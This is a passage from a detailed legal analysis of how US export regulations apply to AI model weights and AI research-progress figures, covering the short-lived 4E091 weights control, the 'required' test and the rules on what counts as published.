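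The lack of a case about test results alone is only weak evidence that BIS considers them harmless. Companies seldom send valuable results without designs or samples, and prosecutors have little reason to base a case on the most doubtful part of a shipment. Asking BIS in advance might not settle the matter either, because under § 734.3(d) companies may not rely on BIS's classifications and advisory opinions as determinations that an item is "subject to the EAR". A company that asked BIS to classify a table of research results could receive a control-list number and still have grounds to argue that the table was never technology.

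### Numbers that identify an item

Most of the performance figures in the EAR are thresholds for classifying items, so their presence doesn't prove that BIS controls performance figures themselves. BIS's definition of an advanced-node chip, for example, includes NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more. The arms-export rules similarly cover software that coordinates the subsystems of missiles with a range of at least 300 kilometres.

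A figure that determines whether a product needs a licence does not necessarily need one itself. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2017) added an entry for certain observation satellites with an aperture, the opening that gathers light, of more than 0.35 metres and up to 0.50 metres. These satellites need a licence for every destination, including Canada, but it does not follow that a measurement of the aperture, such as 0.42 metres, needs one. The 2025 control on AI model weights likewise used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify the models it covered.

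Other numbers are plainly know-how. If an alloy must be heated to 1,050 degrees, that figure is part of the production technology because a metalworker needs it to set the furnace. The distinction depends on whether the number describes the result or an engineer uses it to make the product. A measure of research speed is normally neither a property of a product nor a setting for making one.

On this evidence, the headline figure is at the descriptive end of the scale, close to a chip's advertised speed, and contains less detail than much of the telemetry that BIS lets satellite operators share. The breakdown by month and research area is also mostly descriptive. It resembles readings from the separate parts of a spacecraft, although it describes the work of designing a machine rather than a machine in operation.

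The method-level results are comparable to the study of failed brackets, since they compare design choices and record which ones worked. A row that also gives the setting, such as when to double the batch size, is closer to the furnace temperature. The test tasks in the measurement package are like acceptance criteria if the developer needs them to decide whether a model is good enough. The logs are most like flight-test or engine data. If they record the settings and outcomes of hundreds of experiments, they are at the know-how end of the scale, even though every entry is a measurement.

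## The 2025 control on AI model weights and its removal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has once added a kind of AI data to the Commerce Control List by name. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips and created entry 4E091 for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable AI models.

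The entry covered only the models' weights. If it had also covered the knowledge needed to develop those models, it could have covered some progress figures. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026.

### The text of the entry

The operative heading of 4E091 controls "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" BIS also gave the threshold as "more than" 10^26 in its explanation at the front of the rule, but the regulations use the heading's wording, so "10^26 or more" is correct. The two versions differ only for a model trained on exactly 10^26 operations, which is too fine a distinction to matter in practice.

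The explanation is imprecise in other places too. For example, BIS mentioned a presumption of denial for every licence application involving weights, but the regulation applied it only to some recipients.

An "operation" is a single mathematical step in training. In a technical note, BIS counted the operations needed to train a very simple model. If the model has N parameters, each piece of training data takes 2N operations to pass forward through the model and 4N to pass back and adjust the parameters, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion pieces of text (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26).

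Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total, but collecting and selecting the data did not. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, BIS required the developer to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. Without this provision, a developer could have stayed under the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

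The control defined "parameters" as any values "learned during training". Settings that researchers choose, such as batch size, are not learned in this sense, and neither are benchmark scores.

BIS used training compute because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for performance. It acknowledged that better measures of capability might appear and promised to consider them.

### Open models and a measure of progress inside the entry

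The entry had two exclusions. The first was for published weights, which are already outside the EAR. BIS also gave policy reasons for not controlling open-weight models: small companies and independent safety researchers depend on them, and no open model was then known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could also train an open model further, within limits, without the entry covering the result.

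The second exclusion was for closed models that were less capable than the best open ones. BIS saw little point in controlling the weights of a model when anyone could download a better one. Applying this exclusion meant working out how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open model. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was not controlled. Capability meant performance on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which is a fair description of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

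Suppose matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be outside the entry. If researchers later published a method that halved the compute needed, the figure would drop to 1.5 × 10^26 and the closed model would be controlled again. BIS prevented this by providing that the figure should not decrease with algorithmic improvements.

The entry therefore depended on a kind of progress measure, an estimate of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. BIS expected exporters to rely on its published guidance, on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or on a BIS classification of the model. The entry used the estimate to determine whether weights needed a licence, but did not list the estimate itself as a controlled item. This is a modest precedent because the estimate was based on published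 methods, and a laboratory's private estimate of its own algorithmic progress could reveal more.

### Who needed a licence

BIS required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. It reasoned that anyone who obtains a model's weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards, and that a single leak may be irreversible because ordinary computers can copy and send weights anywhere.

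The main exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, was for companies headquartered in the United States or in any of 18 listed places, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without a licence if they stored the weights under specified security conditions, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies headquartered elsewhere, including in India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, needed a licence, which BIS would presumptively refuse.

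BIS separately allowed permanent employees of American laboratories, whatever their nationality, to work with the weights in the United States without the laboratory needing a deemed-export licence.

The control also covered some models trained abroad, through a foreign-direct-product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under the EAR because of the US technology or equipment used to make it. For example, if a company in Abu Dhabi trained a closed model above the threshold on controlled chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights also became subject to the EAR.

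For this purpose, BIS treated the chips and servers as major components of a "plant" that produces weights, much as it later treated Bosch's microcontrollers as part of the plant that produced a program. On that view, the experiments before the main training run are development and the run itself is production, so production begins before the finished model is released. This makes little difference to whether progress figures count as technology, since information necessary for production is technology too, and nobody needs to know a laboratory's rate of progress to carry out a training run.

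BIS imposed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm alert, BIS had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A developer could therefore sell access to a model in most of the world while keeping the weights in the United States.

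A customer can use a model without receiving its weights, but a foreign regulator can't read a progress figure without receiving all of it. A licence requirement modelled on 4E091 would therefore have restricted progress figures more heavily than 4E091 restricted models.

### Why weights were in the technology group

BIS described AI models as "software programs", yet it put their weights in group E of the control list, which covers technology. It called the new measures "AI Model Weights Technology Controls" and did not explain why it had classified the weights as technology rather than software.

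The EAR's definitions are the likely explanation. Software means programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. The code that runs a model fits this description. The weights are the numbers the code operates on, so they are closer to information the program needs.

Weights also fit the definition of technology under a strict reading of "necessary", unlike the headline figure. The definition includes information necessary for the operation of an item, and BIS observed that a model without trained weights produces "meaningless outputs". Someone who has the code but not the weights has to obtain those weights or train new ones.

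Weights are also a clearer example of technology without instructions than photographs or specifications are, because they are billions of numbers from which no engineer can learn a method.

The deemed-export rule covers technology but not finished programs, so when BIS classified weights as technology, it brought foreign employees of American laboratories within the control. BIS therefore needed an allowance for permanent staff.

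The second consequence, which matters more for measures of progress, is that no entry automatically covered the know-how for developing the weights, because BIS put them in group E. Group E usually contains know-how for items in the other groups. In category 4, entry 4E001 covers technology for the development, production or use of most of the equipment in group A and most of the software in group D, but not technology for developing something that is itself in group E. If BIS had listed weights as software in group D, 4E001 would have automatically covered the know-how for developing them, unless BIS had written an exception. Method-level results could then plausibly have fallen under 4E001, though they would also have had to meet the test of being "required".

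### The finished model, but not the knowledge behind it

Entry 4E091 covered only the weights. BIS stated that the heading listed every controlled item, and the heading mentions only parameters. It does not refer to technology "for the development" of a model, a phrase BIS uses in many other entries.

The chip controls in the same rule show that this was deliberate. In the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, BIS listed the chips and the software and technology for them, but for AI models it listed only 4E091.

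None of the four sample disclosures would therefore have come under the entry as described. The headline figure and the breakdown by research area contain no parameters. The method-level results contain settings and measured savings, but no learned values. Only the measurement package might have included something controlled, because researchers sometimes save copies of a model's weights partway through an experiment and keep them with the logs.

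Even then, most experiments would be far too small to reach the threshold. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so a 40-hour TasteVal attempt comes to around 1.4 × 10^20 operations, about 1/700,000 of the threshold. However, a short experiment that fine-tuned a closed frontier model could produce controlled weights in an afternoon, because the operations from that model's original training would also count.

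The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said open models were less powerful than closed ones partly because "proprietary algorithmic advances" let closed developers get more capability from the same computing resources. A table of method-level results would describe those advances. BIS considered the value of such knowledge but decided to control the weights and the chips instead.

Its reasoning was that architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than weights are to train. A hostile state that obtained the code still could not use the model without its weights. Knowing how to train its own model would not be enough while chips were scarce, because training would require thousands of advanced chips.

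This strategy is sensible but leaves a gap, because better methods reduce the number of chips a rival needs. A change that cuts the compute for a given result by 15 percent helps the rival as much as having about 18 percent more chips, since 1 ÷ 0.85 is roughly 1.18. Several such changes together could offset a good part of a chip shortage. This is an argument for a new control on methods, and perhaps on detailed results, but it does not show that 4E091 already contained one.

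### From the announcement to the removal

The entry remained in the regulations for much longer than many accounts suggest:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule took effect. The Federal Register published it two days later. |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. |
| May 15, 2025 | Exporters would have had to start complying with most of the rule. |
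| November 16, 2026 | BIS filed a new interim final rule for public inspection. |
| November 19, 2026 | The new rule took effect on publication and removed 4E091. |

The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) is typical of the commentary from May 2025. It states that BIS "rescinded" a rule that "was to go into effect on May 15", but the rule had been in effect since January, and May 15 was the compliance date. The May announcement also did not change the text of the regulations. An update to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) is more careful, stating that BIS had "initiated" a rescission and would formalize it later in the Federal Register.

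Official records fit the careful version. The Federal Register (2025) links the original rule to an item on the government's regulatory agenda called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", so repeal was still pending. The Bureau of Industry and Security eventually repealed the rule through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mainly about chips and has its own regulatory number, RIN 0694-AK50. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) gives the citation for the published version.

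For about eighteen months, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for advanced closed weights that the responsible agency had promised not to enforce. A company that sent such weights to India without a licence in early 2026 was relying on that promise. The entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, when Anthropic received its order.

When BIS created the entry, it noted that ECRA exempts such rules from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delayed start. The same exemption would presumably have allowed BIS to end this situation within weeks by deleting the entry.

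Leaving the AI Diffusion Rule in place without enforcing it caused confusion over chips. The rule had rewritten some older licence requirements, and companies began to ask whether those were suspended too. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington in late May 2026, alleging that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions on buying the most advanced AI chips. Two days later, BIS issued guidance that companies still needed licences to supply those chips to businesses with Chinese parent companies, wherever the businesses were located. The agency said this requirement had applied continuously since November 2023.

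The same question about weights seems to have attracted much less attention, probably because 4E091 was new and did not replace an older control. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) noted that the chip guidance issued with the May 2025 announcement did not cover every part of the old rule. The promised replacement had not yet been issued.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS's November 2026 rule removed most of the framework, including the control on model weights (4E091), but kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign-direct-product rule for advanced chips. It also added a licence requirement for chips going to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The parts it kept concern chips, and the foreign-direct-product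 rule for weights has no function without 4E091, which it referred to.

Closed weights are now most likely EAR99, unless another entry covers them. A developer can ordinarily send them to France or India without a licence.

### A precedent for both sides

Supporters of controlling progress figures can take some encouragement from 4E091. BIS identified a new kind of data, defined it in one line, set a numerical threshold and imposed a worldwide licence requirement without first asking for comments. The agency can presumably do something similar for other AI data that meets the definition of "technology".

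Listing evaluation results also has a precedent in entry 5E002, which covers technology for encryption products and which BIS reprinted in the same document. A note to that entry includes "technical data resulting from procedures carried out to evaluate" how certain security features have been implemented. An AI laboratory's experiment logs are comparable in that they can reveal how a system works, but the headline figure is not comparable because it contains no information about implementation.

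Opponents can reply that BIS wrote such a note for encryption but nothing similar for AI, even though the AI rule followed a year of consultation with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. BIS understood that secret methods gave American developers an advantage, yet it left those methods off the list. This is good evidence that in 2025 BIS did not think it was controlling knowledge about AI progress.

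It is weaker evidence about the definition of technology, because technology that BIS leaves off the list is still EAR99. The method-level results may well be EAR99 technology.

The withdrawal is even weaker evidence. Morrison Foerster attributes the May 2025 reversal to protests from industry and US allies over the whole rule, which dealt mostly with chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release on the 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions neither weights nor the repeal. BIS may have concluded that weights don't need a list entry, or it may have dropped the entry along with the rest of a rule it no longer wanted.

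## Whether a progress figure is "required" for any listed item

Most technology entries on the Commerce Control List cover only technology that is "required" for a listed item. No entry has named AI models since BIS removed 4E091, so a table of training methods cannot be "required" for a listed AI model. The "required" limit still matters because BIS could list AI models again, and because AI laboratories also research chips and computer security, which have technology entries.

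### The General Technology Note and the 400 MHz example

The rule comes from the General Technology Note, which applies across the whole control list. Under the version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *General Technology and Software Notes*, BIS controls technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, according to the provisions in each category.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Definitions of Terms* limits "required" to the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions. BIS gives the example of a hypothetical product X, which is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production technologies A, B and C let a manufacturer reach at most 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", because they bring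 the product up to the controlled speed.

A, B and C are all necessary to produce the 400 MHz version, but they are not "required", and a manufacturer can usually export them without a licence.

Under the General Technology Note, technology required for a controlled product remains controlled even when it also applies to a product "controlled at a lower level". D and E therefore stay controlled even when a manufacturer uses them to make a 300 MHz version.

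The threshold can be a characteristic rather than a number. BIS gives the example of an entry for military aircraft that sets no performance level and specifies only that the aircraft is for military use. Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use is then "required", "regardless of significance". Under such an entry, even a minor detail can count if it is peculiar to the listed item.

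BIS explains "peculiarly responsible" most fully in its definition of "specially designed", which uses the same phrase. For example, one list entry covers equipment for setting off explosive charges electrically. Someone could use a garage door opener's electrical signal to set off a charge, but the opener is not specially designed for that purpose because its range is short and its encoding is basic. Equipment with a longer range, stronger encoding and signals meant for detonators would qualify, because it has a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the controlled function.

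That explanation concerns the properties of equipment, so it applies to information only by analogy. But if the phrase means roughly the same thing in both places, the explanation counts against one of the better arguments for controlling progress figures, which is that they point a rival towards promising research. A breakdown by research area may lead a rival to look for a method, which it may eventually find and use to build a better model, but that causal relationship is hardly direct and proximate.

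### The same example with AI models

Suppose, purely hypothetically, that BIS added an entry for technology for developing AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Suppose also that a developer has five methods:

- Methods A, B and C are a standard way of adjusting the model's parameters, a system for feeding in data and a way of dividing the work among chips. Together they allow training runs of up to 9 × 10^25 operations, beyond which the runs keep failing.
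- Method D lets a run continue when chips break down.
- Method E keeps the calculations stable in very long runs. With D and E added, the developer can train models of 10^26 operations and more.

On BIS's reasoning, only D and E would be required.

The headline figure reveals neither. The breakdown might show that work on reliability sped up threefold in the spring. A rival could guess from this that something like D exists, but would still have to invent it.

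For method-level results, the answer depends on what each row discloses. The sample row about a new ordering of the training data would belong with A, B and C rather than D or E, because the ordering also works in small runs. A row reading "recovery from chip failures, 97 percent running time instead of 70" would show that D works without describing it. A row reading "copy the model's state to neighbouring chips every two minutes, 97 percent running time" would disclose most of D, and the developer would need a licence to send it to the destinations covered by the entry.

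The contents of the logs in the measurement package would depend on the size of the experiments. A TasteVal attempt uses a single chip, so its logs would contain nothing about keeping thousands of chips running. Logs from a full-size training run might record every breakdown and recovery and the settings in use at the time, and an engineer could probably reconstruct D and E from them. The test tasks and the code that scores them would reveal neither method.

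Because "required" refers to a portion of technology, one controlled row would not make the whole document controlled. The developer could delete the row about copying the model's state and send the rest.

A chip that runs at 399 MHz, as in BIS's example, needs better engineering to reach 400, but a training run can often get from 9 × 10^25 operations to 10^26 just by continuing. A developer whose chips perform 10^24 operations a day would reach the lower figure after 90 days and the 10^26 threshold after 100. If methods A, B and C keep working for those ten extra days, no technology is peculiarly responsible for crossing the threshold, because the developer crossed it by paying for more computing time. This hypothetical entry might therefore control very little technology, unless BIS applied "peculiarly responsible" much more loosely than in its own example.

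### Methods that save compute

Many of the most valuable advances in AI reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so they help a developer stay below a threshold based on training compute.

In the sample row, a new ordering of the training data reaches the same score with 15 percent less compute. Suppose a model needs 1.1 × 10^26 operations with the old ordering, which is above the hypothetical threshold of 10^26. The new ordering cuts that to 9.35 × 10^25, so it can't be responsible for achieving or exceeding 10^26 operations, because it brings the model below that threshold.

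Developers rarely use such an improvement to train with less compute. They usually use the same compute and get a better model. A developer that uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations with either ordering would cross the threshold both ways, so the new ordering improves the model but isn't what makes it a listed item.

Savings from separate methods also compound. Suppose a foreign laboratory has enough chips for only 8 × 10^25 operations and learns three methods that each save 15 percent. If the savings are independent, the laboratory needs only 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 percent, of the compute it needed before. Its model could then match one that would have taken 1.3 × 10^26 operations with the older methods. The laboratory would have the equivalent of a listed model without having trained one, and on this reading none of the three methods would have been "required" technology. A control based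 on compute would therefore not cover these methods, although they are among the most useful entries in the method-level table.

Some methods both save time in a small run and make a much larger run possible. A method that halves the data that chips have to exchange might do this. If data exchange had stopped the developer at 9 × 10^25 operations, the method would be "required". A reader who saw only the percentage saved could not tell whether the method had made the larger run possible, so the developer would have to classify the method itself.

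The problem comes from using an input, training operations, as the threshold. Better technology raises a chip's clock speed, which is a measure of performance, but it often lowers the number of operations needed to train a model. If BIS instead listed models by what they can do, a method that saves 15 percent could easily take a model with a fixed compute budget over the threshold. The method would then be "required", although the bare statement that research had doubled in speed still would not be.

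### Technology entries that AI research might touch

Without an entry for AI models, a figure could still concern something else on the list. This is plausible because AI systems now help to design chips and find security flaws. The main candidates below come from the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* as it stood in August 2026. BIS's rule of November 2026 changed some of the destinations for chip technology.

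| Entry | Technology covered | Possible connection to AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 3E001 | Development or production of many listed chips, including the advanced chips in 3A090 | AI-assisted chip design |
| 3E002 | Certain microprocessor cores of 32 bits or more | AI-assisted chip design |
| 3E905 | Manufacturing processes for chips with gate-all-around transistors, a recent transistor design | AI that adjusts steps in a chip factory |
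| 3E993 | Certain chipmaking equipment, and ways of speeding up lithography machines | AI that improves factory output |
| 4E001.a and .b | Listed computers and related software, including AI computers in 4A090 | Design of computing clusters |
| 4E001.c | Development of "intrusion software" | AI-assisted cyber research |
| 4E906 | Certain quantum computing components and related software | AI-assisted quantum research |
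| 4E992 | Less powerful computers and some specialised software | AI tools that check large programs |

The wording varies by entry. In 3E001, 3E905 and 4E001.a, BIS refers to the General Technology Note, and in a few others, such as one on polishing silicon wafers, it puts "required" in the entry itself. Parts of 3E993 use "specially designed", which also brings in the peculiarly responsible test. Entry 4E992 simply covers technology "for" development, production or use. The General Technology Note is broad enough to apply there too, though an exporter could rely on that reading more safely if BIS had said so.

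Entry 4E001.a does not cover AI training methods as technology for the "use" of 4A090 equipment, the entry for AI computers, because BIS excluded such technology. Without that exclusion it might, since a laboratory could be said to "use" its computers by training models on them. Some of the same machines may also come under 4A003, which lists computers above a certain speed and has no such exclusion. Training methods are still not covered there because they are not "required" for the controlled characteristic, the computer's peak rate of calculation. A better training method makes better use of that rate without raising it.

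Entry 4E992, which covers technology for software listed in 4D993, does not reach a progress figure either. The source-code paragraph of 4D993 covers only software that generates code from data acquired online from external sensors on the control list, although the heading's phrase "allowing the automatic generation of 'source codes'" sounds like an AI coding agent. Another paragraph covers certain software for proving and validating programs of more than 500,000 instructions, which an AI laboratory might conceivably develop. But a statement of how quickly such a tool had improved would not be technology for developing it, and 4E992 is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so few destinations need a licence.

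### Figures about chip design and manufacture

Suppose a developer privately discloses that AI agents halved the time it took to design its next chip, which is advanced enough to be listed under 3A090. The technology for developing the chip falls under 3E001, so this figure is much more closely connected to a listed item than a figure about training models. But 3A090 covers chips based on their processing performance, and the time spent designing a chip doesn't determine its performance.

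A table of design changes would be different, because a row such as "wider path to on-chip memory, 12 percent more processing performance" might describe a change that helps take the chip over the threshold. Under a chip performance threshold, unlike a compute threshold for AI models, an improvement moves the product towards control. The row would still have to contain enough of the design to count as technology, as with any other method-level result.

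Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule extends the licence requirement for advanced computing items, and the related software and technology, beyond China and many other countries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying companies with US headquarters are excluded. The rule's new control on data centers that serve Chinese-owned companies also covers technology associated with the chips, but neither change makes a training method chip technology.

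For manufacturing, 3E905 includes "process recipes", which BIS defines as the conditions and parameters for a particular process step. It excludes the layout of a chip and the tools used to design it. If an AI system finds a better temperature for a step in making gate-all-around chips, that temperature is part of a recipe and is covered, but a report that AI raised the factory's yield by 4 percent gives no condition or parameter. An AI tool that only helps to draw the chip's layout falls outside 3E905, although 3E001 may still apply to the design.

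Entry 3E993 comes closest to a control on progress. One paragraph covers technology "designed or modified" to increase by more than 1 percent the number of wafers processed per hour by certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. BIS is evidently willing to define technology by the improvement it brings, even a small one. But the paragraph applies to whatever produces the extra wafers. If an AI system found a way to move the wafers that raised output by 3 percent, the instructions for moving them would be listed technology. The 3 percent figure would identify the instructions as listed, much as an aperture identifies a listed satellite, but the figure alone would not speed up anyone else's machine.

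### Figures about cyber research

Entry 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. The law firm alert *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools* explains that this is, roughly, software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures.

The paragraph does not mention the General Technology Note. The note may not apply automatically either, because it concerns technology for items on the control list, and the cyber controls do not capture intrusion software itself, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The better view is still that the technology has to be required, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) described this control as covering "technology required for the development of intrusion software" when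 it first proposed the cyber controls.

The "required" test narrows the intrusion software entry less than the 400 MHz example might suggest. Intrusion software isn't defined by a performance level, so the military aircraft example is the closer comparison. Anything peculiar to making software that evades monitoring could count, however small.

The statement "Our model finds security flaws twice as fast as last year" is not peculiar to making such software. It contains no specific flaw or way to exploit one, and much of the work it describes is defensive. A method-level table listing which evasion techniques worked against which monitoring tools would very likely be covered. Many of the logs from a test in which a model had to break into a protected computer would very likely be covered too, since they would record how it did so. For this item, the measurement package is the most sensitive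 of the four disclosures, and safety evaluators are among the people most likely to ask for it.

Such exports may not need a licence. BIS excludes technology for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", roughly the reporting of flaws to those who can fix them and the handling of attacks. Akin Gump states that technology exported for those purposes is EAR99. The exclusions came from a renegotiation at the Wassenaar Arrangement after cybersecurity companies objected to the 2015 proposal. A general evaluation of how dangerous a model is does not fit either purpose neatly, though parts of it might. If the exclusions don't apply, the technology needs a licence for every country except Canada unless an exception applies. BIS has an exception for cybersecurity exports that an evaluator in Britain may well be able to use.

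Encryption research needs separate analysis because the note to 5E002 mentions data from evaluating security features. Detailed results from an AI system's attack on an encryption product could fall under that entry, even if similarly detailed results about training methods would be unlisted.

### What remains for unlisted technology

Method-level results and logs about training AI models are at most EAR99 if they contain no chip, cyber or other listed technology. The breakdown by research area is also EAR99 under the loose reading of "necessary". Otherwise, like the headline figure, it is not subject to the EAR.

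Whether EAR99 technology needs a licence depends far more on the recipient than on the content. A developer could ordinarily send its unpublished method-level table to a parliamentary committee in London without a licence. Few licence requirements apply to EAR99 items, and those tied to the Entity List are probably the most relevant to research. For many of the companies and universities on that list, BIS requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR.

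Checking the recipient can be difficult. BIS expanded its restrictions to cover affiliates of certain listed entities, then suspended the expansion until November 9, 2026, with the option to extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A developer sharing research results with a foreign company therefore has to find out whether the suspension still holds and, if not, who owns the company. A researcher who emails the table to a co-author at Beihang University, which is on the Entity List, could break the rules even though a colleague may freely send it to Oxford.

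## Publishing a figure compared with sharing it privately

Under the EAR, a researcher may need a licence to email an unpublished table of training results to a co-author at Beihang University, but not to post the same table on a public website where the co-author can read it. Unclassified technology is no longer subject to the EAR once it is published, except for some encryption software and some files for making guns. No similar exclusion covers private sharing, even with a friendly government that promises to keep the information secret.

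### What counts as published

The test is in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Unclassified technology or software is "published" when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section lists five routes:

- a subscription that any individual can obtain or buy
- a library or other collection that is open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend
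- any other unlimited distribution to the public, including posting on a public website
- sending a manuscript, data set, algorithm or the like to co-authors, editors or reviewers, to researchers conducting fundamental research, or to the organizers of an open conference, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it

These are only examples, so a podcast or a press conference should count too.

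Copyright does not count as a restriction on dissemination for this purpose, according to the FAQ that the Bureau of Industry and Security posted in 2016, but a confidentiality agreement does. *Publicly Available Information*, Stony Brook University's guide for its researchers, warns that posting something online does not automatically make it public. A page that only paying customers can open, after promising not to share its contents, would probably not count as public.

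An invitation-only conference can be open if the organizers choose attendees for their scientific competence or experience. But the audience must be free to take notes. If a laboratory presents its breakdown by research area at a workshop that bans note-taking, it has not published the breakdown.

The price of a publication used to matter more. In the 2011 edition of the regulations, BIS considered a consultancy that sold chip-factory manuals for about $15,000 each, although they cost only about $500 to publish. It concluded that the manuals were still subject to the EAR because the price exceeded the cost of reproduction and distribution. The current wording on subscriptions has no price test, so an expensive newsletter about AI research can publish a progress figure if anyone may buy it.

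Information is "unclassified" if the US government has not classified it under Executive Order 13526 or a comparable order. The executive order covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a figure that a company calculates from its own research is ordinarily unclassified, even if the company considers it secret.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its definition of "published", it reported that one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", because a website may be obscure and the definition does not say how long the information must stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the provision and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. It agreed that the definition does not deal with information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and left such cases to other laws.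 It is therefore unclear whether a leaked table of training methods counts as published.

### Technology made public by the transaction itself

A private figure is unpublished until someone posts it, and posting it also sends it abroad. If BIS treated the posting as an export of unpublished technology, then before publishing anything a company would have to determine whether it needed a licence, and the exclusion for published information would be much less useful.

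BIS used to answer this point in the regulations. In a supplement to Part 734, it told a scientist who wanted to send a paper to a foreign journal that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The exclusion in the rule itself also used to include technology that had not yet been published. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from an association of research universities, quotes it as applying to technology that is "already published or will be published", whereas the current text has only "are published".

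The supplement of questions and answers is no longer in the regulations, but its guidance still stands. In its 2016 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved such examples to its website to keep the regulations focused on the criteria. The online version repeats the answer about the foreign journal almost word for word. In the regulations in force in August 2026, BIS still refers readers to these online answers, which it describes as "illustrative, not comprehensive".

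An answer on a website has less legal force than a regulation and is easier to change. But the definition supports the same reading, since it lists internet posting as a means of publishing, and most of what people post was previously unpublished. In another answer, about research under government contracts, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the EAR "do not restrict your ability to publish information." The Bureau also told a researcher at a government-owned laboratory that sharing unpublished results with foreigners may require a licence, "except to publish or otherwise make the information public."

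BIS says it does not control published patents because anyone can get the information from the public record, so export controls could not restrict access to it. The same reasoning explains why BIS does not control a figure that is already public. Whether a company may publish a sensitive figure in the first place depends more on the constitutional limits on stopping publication than on this reasoning.

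A developer could therefore publish all four sample disclosures, except any encryption software in the measurement package, without a BIS licence. If it instead sends an unpublished copy to one person abroad, it exports whatever technology the copy contains. The headline figure probably contains none, while the method-level results probably contain a good deal. If the results are EAR99, most recipients could still receive them without a licence.

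Publishing a figure removes the export-control problem, but Stony Brook University reminds its researchers that sanctions, contracts and duties of confidentiality can still apply to public information.

### The exceptions for encryption software and gun files

Published encryption software in entry 5D002 stays subject to the EAR unless its source code meets conditions in a separate section. The Bureau of Industry and Security's special definition of export for this software includes making it available online to people outside the United States, unless whoever does so takes adequate precautions against unauthorized transfers. For some products, these precautions include checking the internet addresses of the computers that request a copy. But a printed book containing the same source code is not subject to the EAR.

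Under the other exception, software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remains subject to the EAR when someone posts it online in a format ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool.

The firearm exception shows that BIS can withdraw the publication exclusion by rule. The definition BIS adopted in 2016 made an exception only for encryption, and BIS added the firearm exception in January 2020. At the start of 2024, the firearm exception named one control-list entry (BIS 2024). Since an amendment that April, it has named four, though this may partly reflect new entry numbers for guns it already covered.

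The two exceptions in § 734.7 cover only software that a computer can run and files that a machine can use to make a gun. The firearm exception does not cover an article explaining how a gun works. A machine cannot run or make anything from a statement such as "Our research moves twice as fast as a year ago." An exception for progress figures would be the first in § 734.7 to keep ordinary statements of fact under control after publication. The existing exceptions are therefore good evidence that BIS can amend the definition, but they only weakly support amending it that far.

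### Fundamental research and company secrets

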